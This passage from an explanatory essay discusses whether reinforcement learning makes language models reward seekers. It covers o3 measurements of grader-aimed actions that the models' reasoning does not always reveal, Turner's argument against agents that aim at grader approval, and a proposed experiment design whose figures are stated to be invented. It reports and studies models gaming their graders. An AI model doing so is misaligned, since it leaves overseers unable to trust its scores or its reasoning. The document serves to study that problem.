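*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), a course project, repeated the experiment on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The result suggests that this kind of training need not produce reward-seeking, though one negative result on a different model doesn't undermine the o3 findings. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* also describes such motivations as far from certain to arise, especially if developers use *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model during training that a shortcut is allowed, so that rewarding the shortcut doesn't teach it to act against its instructions.

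A simpler way to look for reward-seeking is to read what models write as they reason. In tests designed to bring this out, the two o3 checkpoints reasoned about graders in 30% to 32% of transcripts, but took actions aimed at the grader in 39% to 42%. A model can act on its beliefs about a grader without writing them down, so this method misses some cases.

### Should an agent aim at a grader's approval?

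The alignment researcher Alex Turner argues that developers should avoid building agents whose goal is to get a high evaluation, even from a very good grader. Turner compares two children, one who wants their mother to judge that they are working hard and one who cares about working hard. Only the first child has a reason to mislead the mother.

The problem gets worse as an agent searches more widely. If each step has 10 options, there are 10¹⁰ possible plans with 10 steps and 10²⁰ with 20 steps. If one plan in a billion fools the grader into giving the highest possible score, there are 10 such plans in the first case and 10¹¹ in the second. An agent that searches all the plans for the highest score will find them. Its developers then have to make the grader reliable on every plan the agent could consider, including those good only at fooling it.

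In Turner's example, an agent that cares about diamonds doesn't want to be fooled about them, so it would avoid lines of thought that seemed likely to mislead it. Turner also thinks such an agent could behave well with somewhat imperfect values, while a single large error in a grader can be enough to ruin the outcome of an exhaustive search.

Critics replied that developers still have to give the agent the right values and can make the same mistakes in doing so. If they accidentally reward an agent for producing pictures of diamonds instead of real diamonds, it may come to value the pictures and pursue them just as effectively. A grader can also have errors, as long as the agent can't find them. Considering three plans instead of billions doesn't make an agent safe unless the process that proposed those three was safe.

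Part of the disagreement comes from two different uses of a grader. Turner objects to an agent that aims at a grader's approval, not to developers using graders in training. Training with graders can still produce such an agent, which is why Højmark and colleagues' measurements matter here. Turner's argument gives developers a reason to prefer a model whose behavior doesn't depend on what it thinks the grader wants. The critics are right that the argument doesn't tell developers how to train one, and a model that ignores its graders may still have learned the wrong values from them.

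### A test that separates the causes

In a suitable experiment, researchers would train three copies of one model, each against a different grader, using the same prompts and the same amount of computation. All three graders would then score every model, as would an outside check not used in training, such as an answer key or careful human readers. The invented figures below show the percentage of answers accepted in two possible outcomes.

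| Outcome | Trained on | Grader A | Grader B | Grader C | Outside check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 60 | 60 | 60 | 50 |
| Grader-specific tricks | A | 95 | 62 | 61 | 51 |
| | B | 61 | 95 | 63 | 50 |
| | C | 62 | 63 | 95 | 52 |
| Shared errors | A | 95 | 88 | 86 | 51 |
| | B | 89 | 95 | 87 | 50 |
| | C | 88 | 90 | 95 | 52 |

Let D be the average gain from the grader used in training, O the average gain from the other two, and T the average gain on the outside check. The inflation in the training grader's score then splits into two parts:

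D − T = (D − O) + (O − T).

D − O is the part specific to one grader, and O − T is the part the graders share. In the first outcome, D is 35 points, O is 2 and T is 1, so 33 points are specific to the training grader and 1 is shared. In the second, O is 28, so 7 points are specific and 27 are shared. If the outside check had also risen by 28 points, the same nine scores from the graders would have reflected real improvement, so only the last column distinguishes the two cases.

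The outside check has to cover enough answers. With 500 answers, about half of them correct, the margin of error on each figure is around 4 percentage points, so a 1-point gain can't be distinguished from no gain. For open-ended work, D − O may also include legitimate differences in what the graders value. Researchers can examine this by having all three graders score a set of answers with known faults.

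Training a fourth copy on the average of the three scores would show whether averaging helps. If the graders make different errors, averaging should remove most of the inflation. If they share the same errors, all three graders' scores will probably still rise to around 90% while the outside check stays near 50%.

To look for reward-seeking, the researchers could train a fifth copy with alternating graders, label each prompt with the current grader, and then swap the labels. Suppose grader A accepts 92% of the answers when the label is correct and 62% when it names grader B, while the outside check stays at 51%. The model has then learned to write for the grader named in the label. Since a capable model might recognize swapped labels as a test, the researchers should also try Højmark and colleagues' method of changing its beliefs through training.

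The last step is to freeze each model and train a new adversary against it. The adversary writes ordinary-looking prompts and earns a reward when the model's answer satisfies all three graders but fails the outside check. This check must be practical to run thousands of times, so mathematics and programming are better starting points than medical advice. The researchers should attack the untrained model with the same budget for comparison. If attacks succeed on 5% of prompts against the untrained model and 40% against the one trained with the panel, training has created or enlarged weaknesses that all the graders miss.

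If the adversary finds no weakness, the researchers need to know whether it could have found one. They can plant a known weakness in another copy of the model, for example by training it to give plausible wrong answers to one kind of question, and run the same attack on that copy. If the adversary misses the planted weakness, its failure to find weaknesses in the other models is little evidence that they are safe.
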